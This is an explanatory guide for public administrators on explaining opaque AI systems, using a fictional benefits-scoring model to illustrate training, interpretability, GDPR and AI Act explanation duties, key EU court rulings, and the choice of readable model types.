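# Explaining the behaviour of opaque AI systems to organisations and public administrators

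## What makes an AI system opaque, and what can still be explained

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot usefully follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can inspect its code. Public bodies use such systems to sort cases, check documents and answer questions from the public, but officials still have to account for the results. A claimant may ask why an agency picked out her file, and a court may ask whether the agency had lawful grounds. Explaining an opaque system means giving a true account of its behaviour that the person asking can use. Part of that account may come from inside the system, but much of it can come from elsewhere, such as its training data or the setting in which an agency uses it.

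Ordinary software is seldom opaque in the way AI systems are. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* that programmers could once say what output an input would give, and why, because people had written the rules. In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, a computer derives the rules from examples.

### How training produces a model

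A simple example with a fictional agency, model and numbers shows the process. A benefits agency wants to choose which claims a caseworker, the official who handles individual cases, should check by hand.

The model takes two features, or pieces of information about a case, as input. One records whether the claimant reported income late, and the other whether the reported income fails to match another record. The model combines the two into a score, and a higher score marks a claim as more likely to contain an error. Claims that score above a threshold of 30% go to a caseworker.

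| Late income reports | Income mismatch | Score | Manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | No |
| Yes | No | 15% | No |
| No | Yes | 20% | No |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | Yes |

A late report alone adds 10 percentage points to the lowest score, and a mismatch alone adds 15. If these effects added up, a claim with both would score exactly 30%, which is not above the threshold, and the agency would never check any claims. The actual score is 60%, because in this model the two together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

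To train such a model, the agency would gather old claims that caseworkers had already checked. Each would carry its two features and a label saying whether the check turned up an error. A developer then chooses a type of formula. One that suits this case is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁L + w₂M + w₃LM

where L is 1 if the claimant reported late and 0 if not, and M marks a mismatch in the same way. The left-hand formula squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. The quantities b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the parameters, the numbers that the developer leaves open and that training fills in. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary values, computes scores for the old claims, measures how far those scores fall from the labels, and shifts the parameters so that the error shrinks. It repeats this until further shifts stop helping. The developer finally tries the model on claims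 held back from training.

Values of about −2.94, 1.21, 1.56 and 0.58 reproduce the four scores in the table. For a claim with both features, z is 0.41, and the formula gives 60%.

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from labelled cases, while in unsupervised learning it searches for patterns in unlabelled data. Asatiani and colleagues consider unsupervised models generally harder to explain, because nobody has defined in advance what a right answer looks like.

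### Why knowing the mathematics is not enough

Anyone who can read the formula above can explain every score it gives. The parameter w₁ is the effect of a late report, w₂ is the effect of a mismatch, and w₃ is the extra effect when both occur together.

A neural network uses the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. It passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The developer knows every one of these operations and could, given enough time, recompute any output on paper. But a parameter in a middle layer multiplies a quantity that already mixes many features, so it doesn't have the kind of meaning that w₁ has. Recomputing the score would confirm that it is 60%, but would not give the caseworker a reason to weigh or the claimant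 anything to dispute. Developers can therefore understand a model's mathematical form, as Asatiani and colleagues note, yet find its behaviour after training very hard or impossible to explain. Some training algorithms make explanation harder still by adjusting the model's structure as well as its parameters.

Testing the system from the outside helps, up to a point. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, observe that an experimenter could in principle tabulate a system's behaviour by trying every possible input and recording the response. For the benefits model, that table has only four rows and is shown in full above. Twenty yes-or-no features would need 1,048,576 rows, and fifty would need more than a thousand trillion. An agency can test only a sample of these, so it has to choose the sample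 well.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Complexity is only one reason why people cannot follow an AI system. Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity, and *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) adopts the same division. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. Even if the workings are open, the people concerned may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, however skilled and well informed.

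An agency can reduce secrecy by negotiating access in the purchase contract or by publishing what it has been withholding. It can make up for a lack of skill by hiring people who read code, training its staff, or commissioning a description in plain language. These measures do little about complexity, because an expert with full access to a large neural network still has to interpret the parameters in its middle layers. An agency that buys a neural network from a secretive vendor and employs no data scientist has all three problems, and opening the code would solve only the secrecy.

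A system can be opaque even when its algorithm is simple. Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts used a simple algorithm that a competent person could have explained. According to Asatiani and colleagues, nobody had told government workers or citizens that the scheme paired two incompatible data sources, so it looked like a black box to them. They needed that one fact about the data, and software for explaining complex models would not have helped.

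### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Official documents contradict one another on the field's basic terms. In *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the result means to the user. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses "interpretability" for the understanding of a model's internals, which is close to what NIST calls explainability, and treats transparency as the umbrella term. The international standards bodies use explainability as the umbrella term. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes "a certain terminological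 inconsistency" in the field and is meant to help organisations comply whichever word a regulation uses.

An official reading a contract or a law should therefore check what its drafters meant by "interpretability", since a supplier may deliver it in one sense but not the other. For most administrative purposes, simpler definitions are enough. A system is transparent if people can inspect its operations, and interpretable if they can also understand what they find. An explanation is an account of the system's behaviour that someone gives to someone else.

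Transparency without interpretability is common. Asatiani and colleagues (2021) cite a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, that would remain inscrutable even if every part of it were disclosed. Publishing such a model would satisfy a demand for openness without explaining its behaviour. The reverse also occurs. A benefits agency might keep its four-row table secret so that claimants cannot time their reports to avoid a check, but its own staff would still understand it fully.

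The definition should also include the audience. ISO/IEC define explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The equation for z is an explanation to a statistician, but most claimants would learn nothing from it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local one accounts for a single output. *Transparent AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, with global explanations showing general trends and local ones helping a user understand a specific output. In the benefits model, for example, it is true globally that late reports alone never lead to a manual check. But one claimant might have a mismatch and also have reported late. Without the late report, her claim would have scored 20% and passed unchecked, so the late report made the difference in her case.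 An official who answered her with the global statement would describe the model correctly but mislead her about her own claim. Where nobody can get a local explanation directly from the model, specialists use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards.

### Six places to look for an explanation

Much of an AI system's behaviour can be explained without tracing how the model computes its output. Asatiani and colleagues divide an AI system into six elements, any of which may explain a particular behaviour. They build on Russell and Norvig's concept of an agent. *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, with its success judged by a performance measure. For software, the sensory input can be a file or a network message, and the action can be writing a file or displaying a result.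 Even the benefits model counts as an agent, although it only returns a number. The textbook offers the concept as a tool for analysing systems and doesn't claim that the world divides into agents and non-agents.

The textbook's performance measure corresponds roughly to goals in the framework, its sensors to input data, its actuators to output data, and its environment to the environment. Asatiani and colleagues add the model and its training data.

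| Element | What it is | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that turns an input into an output | Which steps led to a score, where people can trace them |
| Goals | The performance measures that developers train and test against | Why the system tolerates one kind of error in order to avoid another |
| Training data | The past cases that fixed the parameters | Why the system treats one group of cases differently from another |
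| Input data | The information about the present case | Why a sound model gave a wrong result |
| Output data | The scores or decisions that come out | Whether a result, and a reason for it, hold up when a person checks the case |
| Environment | The setting that supplies the inputs and receives the outputs | Why a system fails in a place or for a purpose outside its training |

Suppose the benefits model gives a score of 60% to a claimant who reported her income correctly. A caseworker finds that the claimant's employer sent its payroll file a month late, so the agency compared her March income with her February wages. This explanation comes from the input data, and it is true, the claimant can understand it, and the agency can act on it. The caseworker would have found it just as quickly if the score had come from a neural network.

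Other elements give less precise explanations. If the agency's past checks fell mostly on seasonal workers, whose incomes fluctuate, the training data would help explain why the model tends to rate the combination of features so high. It would not show whether the model was right about a particular claim, which is usually what the claimant wants to know.

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig measure an agent's performance by the state of the world that its actions bring about. In the framework by Asatiani and colleagues, goals are metrics such as accuracy or average prediction error, which measure the quality of the outputs. A benefits model could be highly accurate, but if caseworkers didn't act on its flags, the agency would still pay people the wrong amounts.

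Asatiani and colleagues developed the framework alongside a case study of a single organisation, the Danish Business Authority. In their view, whether explaining the other five elements can make up for an unreadable model depends on the law, the decision's effects on people and ethical considerations. An organisation can also use the elements to set limits on a system. Their 2021 paper calls this envelopment, which means restricting what the system can receive, produce and affect so that its behaviour stays predictable even where nobody can explain it.

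### Five types of system in government

How much each element can help depends on the kind of system. Systems in public use fall into five types, based on where their rules come from and who can inspect them.

**Hand-coded systems**, such as Florida's ACCESS platform for public benefits eligibility, follow rules that people wrote. Some scholars would not call them AI. When such platforms have failed, the cause has typically been a wrongly coded rule or software that distorted the policy, and an investigator with access can find the faulty line of code. Rules that are easy to read can still be unfair in ways their wording doesn't show. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work may disadvantage women who took maternity leave.

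**Glass-box systems** learn their rules from data, but experts can read those rules. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, the same type of formula as the invented benefits model, so auditors can see which variables raise a score. Size is a limit here too, because a regression with thousands of variables is too much for a person to follow, even though it can be inspected.

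**Black-box systems** also learn from data, but even experts cannot usefully read what they have learned. One example is the Danish Business Authority's neural network for spotting unsigned company documents. Auditors have to test such a system's behaviour from outside, and any explanation of its reasoning is an approximation.

**General-purpose systems** are black boxes that a developer has trained on broad tasks, such as predicting the next piece of a text, and that others adapt to their own uses. New York City built its MyCity chatbot for business owners on such models, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority) often cannot inspect the training data or the model because both belong to an outside provider. This secrecy adds to the opacity caused by the model's complexity.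 The system will also produce fluent reasons for its answers, but these may not match what determined the answers.

**Agentic systems** take a series of actions towards a goal, usually with a general-purpose model at the core. The term is much narrower than Russell and Norvig's "agent", which covers all five types. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, to query government data by itself when handling a citizen's request, and plans for it eventually to coordinate several agencies' systems. An explanation of an agentic system has to account for a chain of steps, any of which may have changed the conditions for the next.

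Research on AI in government often overlooks these differences. Of 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025, 50 (55%) gave too little detail to identify the type of system they studied. Another type of system from the one examined was used to motivate the work in 31% of the papers, and 41% drew at least one conclusion too general for the system they studied. Because one such conclusion was enough to count a paper, the share of all conclusions that were too general could be much smaller. However, the checking procedure was lenient, because a second reader could remove judgements of imprecision but not add any, and removed 20 of 148.

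Officials using this literature for guidance should first check which type of system each study examined, because evidence on how caseworkers treat a numerical risk score may not apply to a chatbot that gives written arguments for its answer. Nineteen of the papers clearly studied black-box systems, 11 clearly studied general-purpose systems, and none studied an agentic system.

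## Finding out who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

The type of system limits what an agency can explain. What the agency must explain depends on who is asking, how they want to use the answer, and what the law entitles them to.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on the regulation of public-sector AI, describes good explanations as fitting the recipient's expertise and aims. For example, one person may want to judge whether a system is fair, while another wants to contest a decision. Many policy texts call for explanations but don't specify whether they should be global or local, or given before or after a decision. An agency has to settle much of this itself, and it can start by listing who will ask for explanations.

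| Audience | Typical question | Answer they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Does the system do what we bought it for? | Error rates, workload and known limits, in a page or two |
| Data scientists | Why does the model score this kind of case so high? | Parameters, test results and training data |
| Caseworkers | What should I look at in this file? | The features behind the score, and the system's usual mistakes |
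| Vendors | Is the fault in our model or in your data? | A case they can reproduce, with inputs, output and model version |
| Affected people | Why me, and what can I do about it? | Plain words on the facts used, the system's role and how to object |
| Courts | Did the agency have lawful grounds? | The legal basis, the evidence and a record of who decided what |
| Auditors | Does the system treat some groups worse than others? | Data on many cases, documentation and access for testing |

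### Why one text cannot serve everyone

Suppose the fictional benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a year. Of these, 8,000 have neither a late report nor a mismatch, 1,000 have only a late report, 600 have only a mismatch and 400 have both. If the scores are accurate, about 910 claims contain an error. The agency checks only the 400 claims that score 60% and finds about 240 errors, roughly a quarter of the total. A manager deciding whether to keep the system needs these figures. The agency also checks about 160 people a year whose claims are correct.

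The manager's figures are no use to the claimant whose employer sent its payroll file a month late. She needs to know that the agency compared her reported income with a payroll record, that the two didn't match, that her report also came late, and that she can send in a payslip. Her caseworker needs a warning that payroll files often arrive late, so that he checks the dates before he suspects her. The vendor needs the raw inputs, including the dates of both income figures. A data scientist will want to know whether late payroll files also distorted the past claims used to train the model. A judge may instead ask whether the agency had the power to select claims this way, and whether the caseworker read the payslip.

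The agency should write a separate explanation for each reader, because in a combined document the claimant would have to find the few sentences meant for her among pages of statistics. An auditor checking whether the system flags seasonal workers too often also needs other people's records, which the agency must keep from the claimant. The agency should write all the explanations from a single record of the case so that they don't contradict one another.

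### The duty to give reasons

Agencies had to give people reasons for their decisions long before there were laws on data or AI. In Germany, for example, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. The authority may omit them if it issues the decision with automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case don't call for reasons. At EU level, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions.

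These duties concern the decision, not the software. If the agency cuts a benefit because a claimant earned more than she reported, its reasons are her earnings, the evidence for them and the rule that applies. The 60% score explains only why a caseworker opened the file. It isn't a ground for the cut, because no benefits rule makes a person ineligible for having a high score. An agency that stopped payments on the score alone would have to defend the score as a lawful ground, which is much harder.

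*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) draws a related distinction in credit scoring, between explaining a model's output and justifying it legally. It finds methods that generate explanations inadequate for legal purposes and proposes "justifiable AI", which retrieves the legal rationale or evidence for a result. This appeals to agencies because a sound legal justification can be valid even if nobody can interpret the model. But the justification has to be the actual reason for the decision. If a caseworker cuts a benefit because of the score and then looks up a rule that fits, the claimant gets a reason that hides why the benefit was cut.

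Reasons also help a person decide whether to go to court. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a case involving the police. The Court of Justice held in that case that people need enough information to judge whether there is any point in applying to a court.

### What the GDPR gives a person

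The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties for the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22(2) permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contract and consent, Article 22(3) requires the controller to offer at least human intervention and let the person give her view and contest the decision. Public bodies will more often rely on a law. Article 22(3) doesn't apply then, so the citizen's safeguards come from the authorising law, which the GDPR requires to contain "suitable measures". An administrator therefore has to read that law as well as the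 GDPR.

Article 15(1)(h) applies whichever exception the controller relies on. A person who asks can learn whether the controller makes automated decisions of this kind about her and what consequences it expects them to have for her. She can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the dispute to an objection from 2017, when Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding on its own. Lawmakers left them out of Article 22(3). The phrase "logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover information that controllers must provide without a request,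 often before there is any decision to explain. On this view, a controller owed people only a general description of how its system worked.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, and she can hardly contest a decision without knowing what led to it. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still read Articles 13 to 15 as mainly granting information rather than a substantive right to a detailed explanation. The Court of Justice has since taken a position close to that of Selbst and Powles in a case about a phone contract.

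### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

The Court first had to settle what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weighting of the data secret and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

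On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank made the decision but lacked the information to explain the score. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call the ruling a marked tightening of Article 22.

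A public agency can apply the same test to its own scores. In the benefits example, a caseworker who studies the payslips and decides on that evidence isn't drawing strongly on the score, even though she opened the file because of it. If she routinely cuts payments whenever a flag appears, she probably is drawing strongly on it. The flag alone could also count as a decision if its effects are serious enough. A short look at the file is unlikely to affect anyone "significantly", but freezing a family's payments for two months while they wait for the check very likely would.

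### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an adequate explanation contains

On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

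The company lost, but CK still received no further information. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information it supplied also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city declined because it thought the company had done enough.

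She sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert asked for the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information she was given. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

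The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her state her view and contest the decision. The controller has this duty even when the system is complex.

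The Court ruled that merely handing over a complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation, and the Court did not say that it would be enough in every case.

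The benefits agency could meet this standard in a few sentences:

> We selected your claim for a check because you reported your income late and the amount did not match your employer's payroll record. Together, these gave your claim a score of 60%, and we check claims that score above 30%. Your score would have been 20% if you had reported on time, or 15% if the amounts had matched. You can send us a payslip if the payroll record is wrong.

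The letter is easy to write because the agency can read all four scores from a table. With a neural network, the agency might need a post-hoc explanation, and a plausible but inaccurate one would not be enough because the Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

CK can also ask for a copy of her personal data to check whether it is correct, but the Court based this right on a different part of Article 15(1). A claimant's letter to an agency should therefore ask for both the data and the logic. The Court also said Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the real profile and the favourable result it had given her.

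The Court held that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because the law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. An agency that buys its model therefore cannot refuse an explanation simply by citing the vendor's confidentiality clause, and should make sure its contract obliges the vendor to hand over the material for such a review.

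The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the ruling. Other courts in the EU that face a similar question must follow the Court's interpretation.

### When a human formally decides

Most public decisions carry an official's signature, and that can take them outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses that word to illustrate the limits of the GDPR's rules. Token human involvement isn't enough to avoid Article 22, because EU data protection authorities have held since 2018 that the official must have the authority and competence to depart from the machine's proposal. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, many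 lawyers thought Article 22 no longer applied once a person's involvement ensured that each case was reviewed, regardless of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence.

*SCHUFA* narrowed this gap but did not close it. An official who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may be drawing strongly on them, or may have examined each case and agreed. People affected by the decisions usually can't tell which, and would need an explanation to find out whether they were entitled to one.

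Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, addresses the problem by also covering decisions that humans make. The European Parliament added it in 2023. The Commission's draft and the Council's negotiating position had no similar provision. The article applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

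Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also covers many systems in education, recruitment, policing and migration. Article 86 leaves out the safety components of critical infrastructure.

How much influence the system must have is unclear. The article requires only a decision "on the basis of the output", but Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner reason that legislators would not have passed a rule that added nothing to Article 22. They conclude that Article 86 covers, in principle, any use that by its nature can materially influence the outcome. In the benefits claimant's case, nobody would have checked her claim without the flag, so the score influenced the later cut, but the caseworker based the cut mainly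 on the payslips. She therefore has a good case on the broad reading but a weak one on the recital's wording.

Another dispute concerns Article 6(3), which removes some systems from the high-risk category if they don't materially influence decisions. Most commentators think Article 86 doesn't apply to these systems. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree if the system already falls outside the category at the provider's level. But they don't think a deployer can avoid explaining a decision by saying it used a high-risk system only in a minor way, since deployers could then avoid the duty whenever they liked.

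Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC infers that it doesn't apply where someone can get an explanation under the GDPR, which would leave it mainly for decisions in which a human had a real part. BEUC also argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should apply to both laws, because both use the word "meaningful" and both are meant to let people exercise their rights. That is plausible, but the court interpreted only the GDPR. In June 2026 IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were still preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact.

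An agency can prepare an answer that would satisfy either law. In the benefits case, the agency would add to the letter above that a caseworker made the decision, and would explain what she examined and which rule she applied. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each output a card that gives the explanation and its limitations in a form that both professionals and lay people can follow. A caseworker who knew those limitations would be less likely to repeat a doubtful explanation to a claimant as fact.

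### When Article 86 takes effect

Under the consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended provision on dates, under which the Act applies from that day except for the parts it lists. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which hold most of the rules on high-risk systems, apply later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's own copy, places the article in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", and the Omnibus didn't postpone that chapter.

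Law firms describe the delay in ways that imply different answers about whether Article 86 already applies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) ties the delay to the three sections of Chapter III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* states that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns against assuming a blanket postponement. On these accounts, Article 86 already applies. SZA, by contrast, says the postponement covers "the rules on high-risk AI systems" for the companies that provide or deploy them, which, taken literally, would include Article 86. Neither Cuatrecasas nor SRD Rechtsanwälte mentions the article by name, so the disagreement is about how broadly to read the delay, not directly about the right to an explanation.

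A deployer could argue from the text that Article 86 has no practical effect before December 2027. It covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so no system would legally have that status until then. Against this, Article 86 refers to Annex III, which already lists the systems, so anyone can identify them without waiting for Article 6.

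The argument from Article 111(2) is harder to answer. Under that article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date in December 2027 only if the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Every system an agency uses today entered service before the new date, so a literal reading could exempt the agency from Article 86 until 2030 unless the system's design changes significantly. However, the Omnibus's recitals justify the grace period by the need to keep existing designs on the market without new certification, and an agency can explain a decision without redesigning anything.

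The wording thus supports 2 August 2026 as the formal start, but an agency that refused a request under Article 86 today would have a serious argument for doing so. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because the GDPR and the duty to give reasons may already entitle the person to most of the explanation, and the agency will need a procedure for such requests by 2030 at the latest.

The postponed parts of the scheme include two duties to share information. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they used a high-risk system, and Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. Until these articles apply, people may have a right to an explanation without being told that such a system was used, and agencies have to obtain technical information from their vendors by contract.

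### Rules outside the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it, so it doesn't have the gap found in Article 22. It is government policy rather than statute, and it binds federal departments. Departments rate each system at one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, they must send a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service, including the system's role and the main factors behind the decision. They must do this without being asked, a practice BEUC wants EU guidelines to encourage.

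The UK has kept the distinction between human and automated decisions but relaxed the limits on automated ones. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. For significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement", controllers must give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but don't have to follow them.

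## Choosing a model that people can follow

The benefits agency could write its letter to the claimant in a few sentences because its model has two features and four possible scores. Most models in use have many more features. How well an official can still follow such a model depends largely on its type, which someone usually chooses long before the first claimant asks a question.

### How five types of model produce a score

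A **decision tree** is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. In the benefits example, the first could be whether the incomes match and the second whether the claimant reported on time. Each of the four routes through the tree ends in one of the four scores, and the route fully explains the score. A tree can represent interactions directly, because a late report can count for more when the incomes don't match than when they do. But trees can grow too large to read. Common training methods choose one question at a time and never revisit earlier choices. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that these methods might produce a tree with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

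A **logistic scorecard** adds up points measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. A 5% chance of an error is −2.94. A late report adds 1.21 and a mismatch adds 1.56, whatever else is in the file. The logistic formula then turns the total back into a percentage.

An official can work out a score by hand if the points are whole numbers. One scorecard in Rudin's paper predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five items on age and past arrests, four worth one point each and one that subtracts a point. Totals range from −1 to 4, corresponding to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%. Rounding the weights of an existing model tends to make it less accurate. If the benefits agency rounded −2.94, 1.21 and 1.56 to −3, 1 and 2, the score for a mismatch alone would rise from 20% to 27%. An algorithm can instead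 search for the best whole numbers during training, but that takes much more computation.

An **explainable boosting machine** (EBM) gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight. The training algorithm builds each curve from many small trees that use only that feature. An EBM is a generalised additive model, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as a sum of functions of single features. Suppose the benefits model recorded how many days late a report was. A simple scorecard would add the same amount for every day, but an EBM could learn that the first ten days make no difference and that the score climbs steeply after thirty. To read a score, an official finds the claimant's value on each curve and adds up the results.

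**Gradient boosting** also adds up small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, but a tree can use several features at once. A set of graphs, one per feature, then can't account for the whole score. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a popular version, xgboost, with more than 60 features to select welfare recipients for re-examination.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a report on the Rotterdam case, an advisory committee judged xgboost too complex to explain to citizens and suggested methods such as logistic regression. With xgboost, a city could tell a person it had selected only that a certain number of trees had selected her because of her age and a certain number because of her housing. Even that explanation is too simple, because boosted trees add numbers together and don't vote. The committee wanted something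 closer to "your age is between A and B and you have housing type C".

A **neural network** can form interactions in its middle layers. In the benefits example, one unit could compute L + M − 1 and pass the result on only if it is positive. The unit's output is then 1 for a claim with both features and 0 for any other, and the next layer could multiply it by 0.58. That unit is easy to understand because a person designed it. Training rarely produces units this clear, which is why the middle layers are hard to interpret.

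### What an interaction costs the reader

For a claim with both features, a scorecard without the interaction gives −2.94 + 1.21 + 1.56 = −0.17, or about 46%, but the correct score is 60%. If the agency retrained the scorecard on its 10,000 claims, the algorithm would shift all the weights to reduce this error, and the scores for other claimants would become less accurate.

| Claim | With interaction | Without it, same weights | Without it, retrained |
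|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Late reports only | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Mismatch only | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Both | 60% | 46% | 55% |

All three versions select the same 400 claims at a threshold of 30%, so an agency that uses the model only for selection loses nothing by choosing the simpler scorecard. But the middle version would mislead a manager who uses its scores to plan work, because it predicts about 180 errors among those claims when there are actually 240. If the agency raised the threshold to 50%, that version would select no claims.

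The model needs only one pairwise term to fix this, the 0.58 that the original formula adds when both features are present. But the agency can then no longer state the effect of a late report as a single number, because it is 1.21 for a claimant without a mismatch and 1.79 for one with a mismatch. An official explaining a score has to look at both features together.

One such term is easy to follow, but 15 features can form 105 pairs, and 50 can form 1,225. Developers of EBMs therefore usually keep only the strongest pairs and show each as a small grid. Interactions between three or more features don't fit on a grid, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data where such interactions dominate.

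### Do readable models predict less well?

Asatiani and colleagues (2021) describe the usual view that complex models often predict more accurately but simple ones are easier to explain, so an organisation has to trade some accuracy for ease of explanation, or the reverse. If a benefits agency gave up accuracy for a simpler model, it would check more people whose claims are correct.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be understandable. The argument concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as income or number of addresses. On such data, Rudin writes, logistic regression or a short list of rules often performs about as well as boosted trees or a neural network once someone has prepared the data properly. A widely seen diagram of the trade-off, from a funding call by the US defence research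 agency DARPA, showed no real data and had no scale on its axes.

Rudin also objects that most comparisons use a fixed dataset. In practice, a data scientist looks at what a model has learned, notices something wrong with the data, corrects it and trains again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly, and in the end the most accurate models were simple ones. This is one researcher's experience of one project, but the same could plausibly happen at any agency with messy records.

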